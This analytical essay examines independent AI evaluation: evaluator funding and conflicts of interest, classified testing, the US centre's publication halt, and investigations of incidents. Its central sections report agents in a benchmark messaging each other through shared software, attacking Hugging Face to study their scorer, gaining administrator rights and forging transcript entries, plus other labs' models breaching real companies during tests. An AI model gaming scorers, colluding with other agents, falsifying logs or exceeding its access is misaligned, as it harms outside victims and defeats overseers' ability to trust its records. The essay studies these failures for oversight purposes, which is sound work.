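The US centre is working on such methods with the nonprofit OpenMined. ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* describes a research agreement under which they will use OpenMined's software, including PySyft, which lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying it. They aim to evaluate systems without anyone having to share the data, the model or the benchmark. The centre expects to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

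Whether this protects testers will depend on the design. Bucknall and colleagues object that one earlier proposal for remote auditing required the model's owner to read and approve all of the auditor's code. That would prevent theft of the weights but reveal the test to the owner. A simpler improvement would be to give every version of a model an identifier, so that testers and customers could check whether they had used the same version. The identifier need not reveal anything about how the model works.

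Keeping the testers' approach secret from the lab can also make a test worse. After METR, then called ARC, audited an early Anthropic model, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about its approach. Testers could get much of that help and stay independent by working with the lab on practice tasks and then running hidden tasks alone.

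### Knowledge that only governments have

Some tests require knowledge that labs are not allowed to have. A tester checking whether a model reveals nuclear weapons secrets has to recognise a correct answer, and the correct answers are classified. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has the necessary experts and has worked with Anthropic to assess the nuclear risks of Claude models.

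The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified fields, where developers may lack the data and expertise. The US centre's agreements allow testing in classified environments, so specialists from other agencies can use material they could not send to a company.

Mutual privacy is hardest to achieve here. The government can't show the lab its questions, and the lab may not want to hand over its weights. Even after a successful test, the government may be able to tell the lab only that an answer was dangerous, not which part of it was correct. The lab can block that kind of answer but may not understand the weakness well enough to predict where else it will appear.

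Everyone else sees only a verdict. It is worth more than a lab's guess about secrets its staff don't know, but outsiders can't check whether the questions covered the right material or the pass mark was sensible. They depend on the agency's competence and its freedom to report bad news. This makes it more troubling that, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) revealed, a White House office recently asked officials at the US centre to report to it informally. An agency could still publish the model version, the state of the model's safeguards, the length of the test and whether it had fixed the pass mark in advance, and a second laboratory with the right clearance could repeat the test.

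## Incident investigations and monitoring after release

Incidents can provide evidence that nobody planned to collect. UK AISI's tests on cyber ranges had not established whether a model could break into a working business. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was defending itself and had not agreed to take part in a test, showing that such a break-in was possible in at least one case.

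Incidents are much weaker evidence about how often such things happen. They are few, nobody can rerun them with one condition changed, and outsiders hear only of those that somebody noticed and disclosed. The company that ran the model also holds most of the records. Willison recounts that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. The announcement also didn't name Artifactory, the software through which the agents had reached the internet. According to Fortune (2026), the public learned the name only when OpenAI disclosed it 12 days later.

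### How METR investigated the break-in

OpenAI asked METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research to analyse the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood did the work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that this included six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis.

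The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records date from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

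The incident began in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, but they all installed software through the same copy of Artifactory. On 8 July, agents discovered they could leave each other messages there in folder names. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

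The investigators' two main sources were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. At first OpenAI chose the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could have left out agents that were involved in other ways. The third set of transcripts came from a simple search for any agent that had accessed the message board.

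| Visit | Transcripts available | Estimated share of relevant agent activity |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

The last column comes from a check that other investigators could copy. Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. In the final set, they found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. They conclude that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the messages, which is slightly stronger than the sample supports, since the 95% confidence interval for 99 out of 100 starts at about 94.6%. Without this check, nobody would have known in early August that most of the activity was missing.

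The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the team looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and interpolated between them. When they hid one known time and estimated it from its neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of about 139,000 estimates were within five minutes. This test over-represents stretches with many known times. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, so the order of events within a busy hour is less certain than the order of the main steps.

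### Why the agents joined, and how sure METR is

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. They had worked out within hours how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Much of the message board was about how to fool this scorer. The agents hoped to find information about it on Hugging Face's servers.

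Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping their peers. An agent could have several motives. The researchers classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. Of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90% joined. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 therefore understates how readily agents joined, because many of the others had stopped running before the attack.

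The motives are less certain than they look in the figures, because an AI system assigned them and the team had no time to inspect the classifications in detail. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so people could read only small parts. The investigators relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents overlooked data, invented differences between datasets, and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had disguised malicious code as a routine diagnostic, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

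Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied to them. Running a second model from another company on a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check. People could also have classified the motives of 30 or 40 of the 100 agents by hand to see how often their classifications matched the model's.

The counts of rarer behaviour are best read as minimums, because a search for falsified records missed at least one case that the investigators already knew about. A similar search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

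Some agents had learned to falsify transcripts, making them show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain these false entries. All the examples the team found were small and obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". The team found no sign of anything more ambitious, though it could not have detected a perfect forgery.

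The investigators could not run the main model, an internal research model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They therefore could not do the most informative experiment, putting the model in the same situation with a solvable task. They also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and relied on the company's word that the transcripts were unredacted. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

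### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day, 26 August, and neither METR nor Redwood had seen it beforehand. It covers much that the outside inquiry left out, including the weeks before the attack. Agents had been leaving each other notes in Artifactory since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights in Artifactory, and the tests resumed two days later.

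OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. An alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, was about agents inside OpenAI's own systems, and its staff connected it to the attack the next day. OpenAI's first public statement (2026), on 21 July, credited its security team with discovering the "anomalous activity internally". That was true of the later activity but misleading about the attack. Anyone using a company's first statement as evidence should expect such details to change.

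Only OpenAI could supply the evidence from training. It reviewed past training runs and found that agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind rose sharply. These findings plausibly explain where the behaviour came from, but the explanation would be stronger if OpenAI had repeated part of the training without the rewards for cheating, or let outsiders check how it classified the transcripts.

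OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Impossible tasks clearly played a large part. ExploitGym's creators estimate that a higher share of the tasks, 30–40%, cannot be solved with the intended flaw, but some of those may count as solved because a model used a different flaw or cheated.

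The two accounts disagree on two points:

- **Motive.** OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues think most wanted to understand the scorer. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since 89 of the 100 agents expressed interest in solutions or records too. But it matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason to learn about the scorer.
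- **Altered records.** OpenAI states that no attempt it observed to falsify commands affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Unless the monitors use a different set of logs, METR's account is the better supported, because it gives examples.

### What other companies disclosed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organizations. Android Authority's *Claude hacked three real companies* reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved in the three incidents. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they had a live connection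 because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but most of the runs may have had no internet access, so the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can could be far higher. The models' beliefs also differed from those in OpenAI's case. An agent that is told everything is simulated and then treats a real server as part of the exercise has made a mistake. Many of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but continued.

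The incidents dated from April, but Anthropic noticed them only in the July review. According to McCann (2026), in *OpenAI, Now Anthropic*, two of the three organizations didn't know about the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. Incident counts omit any intrusion that neither the tester nor the victim notices.

In August, Meta said that Irregular had accidentally given a model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Irregular said the fault was the same one Anthropic had already disclosed, and denied that the model had escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* notes that Meta has not named the affected company or the systems involved, so outsiders can't tell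 whose description is more accurate. Because both labs' incidents came from one contractor's set-up, they are not independent evidence that test environments are generally unsafe.

Willison reports that Google had known of similar cases since July but disclosed them only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Google didn't consider them worth announcing because its model had caused no harm and had stopped once it recognised a real company. Such cases are scientifically valuable because if companies publish only the incidents in which a model carried on, readers will overestimate how often models do so. Willison also describes an outside report that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public store of software packages. OpenAI had not disclosed the attack.

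Government testers have had the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by UK AISI, which had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Test environments as scientific instruments

A system under test should not be able to tamper with its own measurement, but in ExploitGym, as OpenAI ran it, the agents could. They studied the scorer, prepared altered versions of the programs they had to attack, and falsified some of the records. OpenAI had not switched on any check of how an agent obtained its flag, so the agents could have earned perfect scores by submitting the flags they had calculated. The scores kept some value partly because the agents mistakenly believed that somebody was checking.

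Communication between agents also undermines the usual error bars, because the runs are no longer independent. If the results of any two of *n* runs have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent runs that would give equally precise results is

effective number of runs = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 1,200 runs have a correlation of only 0.01 with one another, the effective sample size is about 92. The error bars would need to be about 3.6 times as wide as the standard formula gives, and nobody could tell this from the scores alone.

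Chemists check their instruments with blanks, samples known to contain none of the substance they are looking for. Testers of agents could likewise include a few tasks they know are impossible. Any success on these would reveal cheating or a scoring fault. ExploitGym contained such tasks by accident, and the incident also shows that they can be dangerous, because impossible tasks drive persistent agents to look for other ways out. Testers would have to check the sandbox first, ideally by having people or other agents try to break out of it.

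The conditions of a capability test also limit what an incident during the test can show about products. OpenAI had removed safeguards to see how much its models could do. In experiments after the incident, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The company calls similar experiments with its coding agent preliminary. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring if a product has a hundred times as many users as the test had runs, because more use gives more chances for an attack.

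### Measuring models in use

Routine monitoring after release can supply the denominator that incidents lack. NIST's report AI 800-4 examines how organizations monitor AI systems in use and where the gaps are. For chatbots and agents, the largest gap for outsiders is access, because only the labs have records of what millions of people ask and what the models do in response.

Even with the records, serious problems are hard to count because they are rare. Suppose a lab's model handles 10 million sessions in a week and does something seriously wrong in 100 of them. An automated monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about 10,090 alarms, of which 90 are genuine. Staff have to review more than a hundred alarms, on average, to find one genuine case. They may also fail to recognise it, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June.

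It is harder still to know what the monitor missed. Even if reviewers read 3,000 unflagged sessions and find nothing wrong, the 10 million sessions could still contain almost 10,000 missed cases. A better method is to test the monitor on known examples of bad behaviour. OpenAI did this with transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript. This is good evidence about similar attacks, but weaker evidence about behaviour nobody has seen yet.

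Labs could publish the results of such monitoring without revealing anyone's conversations. Outsiders would need to know how many sessions were monitored, the share flagged, the share that people confirmed as problems, and the monitor's success rate on known cases. A change in the number of confirmed problems is hard to interpret without these figures, since it may reflect a better monitor, more users or a worse model.

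METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigations would try to find what motivated the model and how training produced that motive. Ideally, independent researchers would lead them, or at least review them. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI examined what motivated the model but not how training produced that motive, because the agreement left out training.

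On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for AI incidents that also call for independent evaluators and for reporting. Because the practices are voluntary, a company that decides an intrusion is too minor to announce, as Google did, can still keep it private. Reports would help measurement most if they included near misses and the number of runs searched, as Anthropic's disclosure did. Companies could also help investigators by keeping the model involved in a secure place where outsiders could run it. Without the model, investigators can reconstruct what happened but cannot test why.

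## Money, access and the right to publish

OpenAI paid METR nothing for the Hugging Face inquiry, but it chose the investigators, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from the report. Most outside evidence about unreleased models comes from arrangements like this one. Whoever pays for a test, gives the testers access or controls publication can influence what the public learns, and so can the testers' former colleagues and friends.

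### Who pays

METR does not take money from AI companies, and it refuses donations that frontier labs' employees make or direct. It lists foundations, wealthy individuals, pooled charitable funds and UK AISI among its supporters, and it also reports a small contract from the European AI Office.

Donors have become much more generous. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 (CNBC, 2026). The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may spread a commitment over several years. Even spread over three years, $71 million would be about $24 million a year, well above the 2024 figure.

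With that much money, METR could have paid for its own model access in the Hugging Face inquiry, which was worth about $400,000. It could not have bought the transcripts or an unreleased model, because only the developer can provide them. In a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR acknowledges that its work with non-public models and its free computing give it a reason to keep relations with AI companies "cordial". Refusing fees removes an evaluator's dependence on AI companies only for what other funders' money can buy.

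Donors who fund research on catastrophic risks may also find an alarming result more interesting than a dull one. METR has published results that such donors might not have hoped for, including the trial in which AI slowed programmers down, so there is little sign that donors decide what it reports. A smaller problem is that UK AISI, which gave METR a grant, measures many of the same abilities, so when the two agree, their findings may not be fully independent.

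Commercial evaluators need customers. Vals AI grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Its investors will expect a return. Businesses choosing between models will pay for accurate rankings, but developers would prefer rankings that favor their own models. Vals can at least test released models without asking anyone's permission.

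Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that small evaluators can come to rely on contracts from a single AI company. They point to research on financial auditing, where such incentives tilt findings in management's favour, and to Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it was auditing Enron's accounts. How strong the temptation is depends on how concentrated an evaluator's income is:

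expected loss from a critical report = client's share of income × increase in the chance of losing the client

Suppose a critical report raises the chance of losing a client by 30 percentage points. For an evaluator that gets 60% of its income from that client, the expected cost of the report is 18% of its income. With five equal clients, the expected cost is 6%. An evaluator that works only for the largest American labs can't spread its income much further, because there are about five of them.

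In mid-September, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards and assess its models' behaviour. Anthropic is paying for this directly, which it says is justified because the work is urgent. NPR found that Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, to promote Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. Neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict.

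The second connection is more troubling than the fee, because it puts Accenture in a position like Andersen's. A critical safety report could hurt sales of a product that Accenture helps to promote. Nobody has shown that the connection has influenced a finding, but the two companies could easily have disclosed it. Anthropic accepts that its arrangement is a stopgap and says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

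### A clearinghouse for audits

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pool fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. A lab could not then drop an auditor for writing a critical report, so the increase in the chance of losing the client, in the formula above, would fall towards zero.

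Neutral assignment would also stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Suppose three auditors each have an independent 30% chance of passing a model with a serious flaw. A company assigned one of them would get a pass 30% of the time, but if it could hire all three and publish only the best report, it would get one 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Private testing on Chatbot Arena similarly let providers publish only their best results.

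The scheme's weak point is that membership is voluntary. A company can't replace an auditor it dislikes, but it can leave the scheme. If five companies pay equal fees, one departure costs the clearinghouse a fifth of its income, so companies regain some of the leverage the scheme was meant to remove. Companies with the most to hide also have the least reason to join. Compulsory fees would solve both problems, and a rule that government departments buy only from members would partly solve them.

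The Federation exaggerates when it writes that safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. DeepSeek did not choose the tests or the tester when the US centre evaluated V4 Pro, and academics regularly test commercial models. The description does fit most tests of unreleased models, where a clearinghouse would be most useful.

Koivula and Tlaie's preferred precedent is the TÜV, the German system of technical inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. An association that insures what it inspects has a strong reason to find faults, because it pays for the ones it misses. A pooled fund for AI evaluation would lack that incentive unless insurers or courts made somebody in the scheme pay for failures.

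### Four days with Astra

Even a well-funded evaluator can have too little time to test a model. SecureBio reduced the scope of its pre-release assessment of Astra to fit the five business days it had agreed on with OpenAI, then got only four. Dave Kasten of the research group Palisade told NPR that outside evaluators often receive only 10 to 14 days' notice of a test.

Because SecureBio follows AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organizations have adopted, the public knows that OpenAI gave it four days for testing. The standard includes questions about testing conditions and conflicts of interest, and it states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. It could not make OpenAI wait, but it gave readers a reason to trust the result less. If a lab regularly allows a fifth of the recommended time, that will be on record too.

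Evaluators could go further and refuse to work on such terms. An evaluator that refuses alone loses its access, and the lab can turn to a less demanding one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and that changing this would take a law. A joint refusal might also work, since there are only a few dozen evaluation organizations in the world. But it is harder to organize now that large consulting firms have entered the field, because they can supply staff quickly and may want other business from the labs.

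METR has gained more access to AI labs over time, but it has no right to that access. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said that nobody should think it had audited GPT-4 or Claude. Its work on those models consisted of informal pilots, and the labs had made no formal commitments about access. METR has since spent days in OpenAI's offices and, for its first Frontier Risk Report, tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of these four companies could decline to take part next time.

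### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedding evaluators is supposed to give them more time. Somebody who works in the building for months can follow a model through training, repeat a failed test and read internal records as they appear. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed Anthropic's plan. In late September executives of those two companies, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump, agreeing to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to CNBC.

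Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure the results of this access are useful. Anthropic has conceded that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they find. Without such standards, an embedded evaluator may learn a lot that never reaches anyone outside the lab. The evaluator also has more to lose than a visiting one, because the lab can end the arrangement after one unwelcome report.

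METR's recent work at Anthropic is more encouraging. Anthropic is discussing a trial of some elements of embedded evaluation with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money. METR, which Anthropic did not pay, has also published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. Critics then used METR's estimate of about 1.9 to argue against Anthropic's decision.

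OpenAI's plans for embedding ran into a dispute about what employees may tell outsiders. In the autumn the company dismissed three people for, in a spokesperson's words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with third-party evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

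OpenAI disputed that account. It said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors, remained committed to embedding them, and would build on its existing work with METR and Redwood Research.

The two accounts of the dismissals may describe the same events. If an employee gave an evaluator something that OpenAI considered confidential, OpenAI could call it a breach of policy and the employee could call it talking to an evaluator. Outsiders can't judge between them because neither side has made public what information was shared or whether an agreement entitled the evaluator to it. Whoever is right, the dismissals are bad for measurement. Evaluators rely on staff to volunteer which logs are incomplete or which test was abandoned, and staff who fear for their jobs will answer only what they are asked.

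OpenAI could repair much of the damage with a written rule that lists what employees may tell assessors without asking a manager and names someone who can quickly approve the rest. The contracts OpenAI was negotiating would be an obvious place for it.

### Colleagues and shareholders

Many evaluators used to work at the companies they evaluate. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before founding METR in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. Former employees are not necessarily sympathetic to the lab they left, and Barnes described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees.

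Social ties continue after people leave the labs. METR discloses that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts lab staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that expert evaluators will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess during their careers.

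Owning a lab's shares is a more concrete conflict of interest than having friends there. Former employees often can't sell their stock for some time, as Koivula and Tlaie point out. An evaluator with $1 million of a lab's shares would lose $50,000 if a critical report cut the lab's value by 5%. Unlike friendships, shareholdings are simple to check, and the conflict is simple to remedy by keeping people who still own the shares off work on that lab's models.

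Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off period when they move between a lab and an audit firm, in either direction. Disclosure takes little effort and should be universal. A long cooling-off period for people leaving the labs would do more harm than it does in accounting, because their knowledge goes out of date faster. Someone who left a lab in December 2024 and waited two years would start auditing in December 2026, having left before o3 was released. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so losing a handful of recent arrivals from the labs would hurt its work.

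It would make more sense to keep people who leave a lab to become evaluators away from their former employer's models, but let them assess other companies' models immediately. Moves from evaluator to lab deserve a stricter rule, because an evaluator who hopes a lab will hire them next year has a reason to judge it leniently now.

### What a lab can keep out of a report

Labs can also influence outside evidence after testing ends. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no control over the rest of the text. This is better than letting a lab approve the whole report, because METR can still publish conclusions the lab dislikes. But METR can't always show why it reached a conclusion, so readers may have to take it on trust.

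A test of Google's Gemini shows that secure technology doesn't solve this problem. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, ran the test inside a secure enclave on Google's hardware. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides approved the code before the encrypted prompts and the model's weights were loaded into the enclave. Google never saw the prompts, AVERI never saw the weights, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results.

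The method was a practical answer to the mutual privacy problem. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. To give the public assurance, the two sides would have had to agree before the test on a minimum that AVERI could publish whatever the result, such as the overall score, its uncertainty and the model version.

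### The American halt

Government testers don't depend on fees, but they answer to superiors who may control when their results are shared. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. According to a letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

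Within about a week, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross ordered the US centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the new policy into effect, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also had the centre take down its announcement of the May testing agreements, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had described as a sharp change from a hands-off policy. The centre continued to test models internally, but CNN reports that its staff could not communicate with the public or attend meetings with other agencies.

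In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad. NIST has continued to release documents on methods, and the centre has even published some assessments of models:

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| 23 July | Assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Chinese model |
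| August | Draft framework for customized assessments (NIST AI 200-2) | Method |
| After 14 August | Item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
| 16 October | Practices for AI incidents, with the NSA and CISA | Method |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on uplift studies | Method |

None of these assessments is of an American model. One innocent explanation is that developers release the weights of these Chinese models, so the centre needs no confidential agreement to test them and reveals little by describing them. But the pattern also suits a government that wants customers to buy American. Senator Budd's letter praises the centre for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for exposing DeepSeek's security weaknesses.

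American models appear in these reports as a standard of comparison. In the joint report with UK AISI, NIST found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the report does not show whether those would have worked. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models, but this comparison does not show how well the safeguards on either side work.

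The June order probably changed less than the headlines suggested. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes two joint pre-release evaluations with UK AISI, both from before June 2025, when the US AI Safety Institute became the centre. Before the order, the centre had published only a few of its more than 40 evaluations, and the order let officials outside the centre narrow that selection further.

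A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, and the NSA knows more about attackers than NIST does. These concerns justify withholding methods and successful prompts, but not the fact that a test took place or the list of companies that have agreed to be tested.

### A small agency with no director

The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to AP. CNN puts the US centre's funding at less than $15 million and its staff at roughly 30. With that many staff, $10 million would be about $330,000 per person for all expenses, including salaries and computing. METR's recent commitments equal seven years of the centre's funding at $10 million a year.

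Its leadership has been as precarious as its budget. In April a former Anthropic researcher became director, and the White House asked for his resignation within days. The Hindustan Times reports that some officials attribute this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as well. The informal request to report to a White House office makes it even less clear who decides what the centre may publish.

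OpenAI has called for the centre to have more money and responsibility. That would help with testing, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the law doesn't define the centre's responsibilities, so a bigger budget might not bring more authority. Congress could define them and require the centre to publish a short summary of every completed evaluation within a fixed time. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for federal agencies to remain independent, so a duty to publish would probably protect the evidence better than a promise of independence.

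Working with other governments already gives some protection. If two institutes test a model together and each may publish, an official in one country can't suppress the result alone. The Kimi K3 report, on which UK AISI was a partner, came out seven weeks after the executive order. Nobody has said that the partnership is why it was published, and it concerned a Chinese model. A joint report on an American model would be a much better test of whether partnerships protect publication.

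### Does outside evaluation mainly serve the labs?

Some campaigners against superintelligent AI think reforms of this kind are misdirected. They argue that outside evaluation benefits the labs more than the public, and that donors should fund campaigns for laws instead.

The campaigners argue that bad evaluation results were supposed to trigger action, such as delaying a release. No law requires this, and they know of no case in which an outside evaluation forced a company to hold back a model. They also argue that evaluators lend the labs credibility. Evaluators depend on the labs for access, list them as partners and, according to insiders whom the campaigners cite, avoid criticizing them publicly for fear of losing that access.

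Defenders reply that laws need a means of enforcement, and that legislators can more easily require outside tests if some organizations already know how to run them. They compare AI with medicines in the United States, where the requirement to prove that a drug works came only in 1962, after decades of weaker rules and a public scandal. They also note that the EU, California and New York have passed AI laws, and argue that evaluators' work helped.

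Bills in Congress and in California this year rely on independent evaluators, which supports the defenders against the claim that evaluation crowds out legislation. Campaigners might have won stricter laws with METR's money, but nobody can test that.

The campaigners' argument about the burden of proof is stronger. A lab may now release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, and the campaigners would instead require the lab to show that it is safe. The table shows how much this matters for an uplift trial with 55 people in each group, about the median size, where 10% of novices succeed without the model. It gives the approximate chance that the lab may release a model under each rule.

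| Rule | Model that doubles success to 20% | Model that has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Release unless the trial finds a significant uplift | 68% | 98% |
| Release only if the trial shows an uplift below 5 points | 1% | 22% |

The same trial passes the dangerous model two thirds of the time under the present rule and almost never under the stricter one. These rates are the same whether or not the evaluator is independent. Most harmless models also fail under the stricter rule, but with about 445 people in each group, a harmless model would pass 80% of the time. The stricter rule therefore gives the lab a reason to pay for a larger trial, whereas the present rule rewards a small trial that finds nothing.

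None of this makes evaluation useless, since both rules need somebody to run the trial.

The critics' further claim that reassuring results do harm even when they are true, because they make people complacent, is harder to accept. One such result comes from Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Anyone deciding where to spend safety money needs to know that. An evaluator who published only alarming findings would be selecting results just as labs do when they advertise their best scores, and readers would soon learn to discount those findings.

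### How much an audit can promise

Brundage and colleagues propose going beyond tests of single models to audit the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. Each audit would carry an AI Assurance Level (AAL) from 1 to 4, describing how much confidence its conclusions deserve. This differs from an access level, which describes what testers can see.

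Brundage and colleagues equate AAL-1 with the best of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly discuss a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less trust in the company's statements and a wider view of the company. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every developer whose models are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 soon for the leaders. They judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

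The investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry had to take OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, which shows why the top level is so far off. To rule out deception, they would have needed direct access to the systems that produced the records and some way of knowing those systems were complete.

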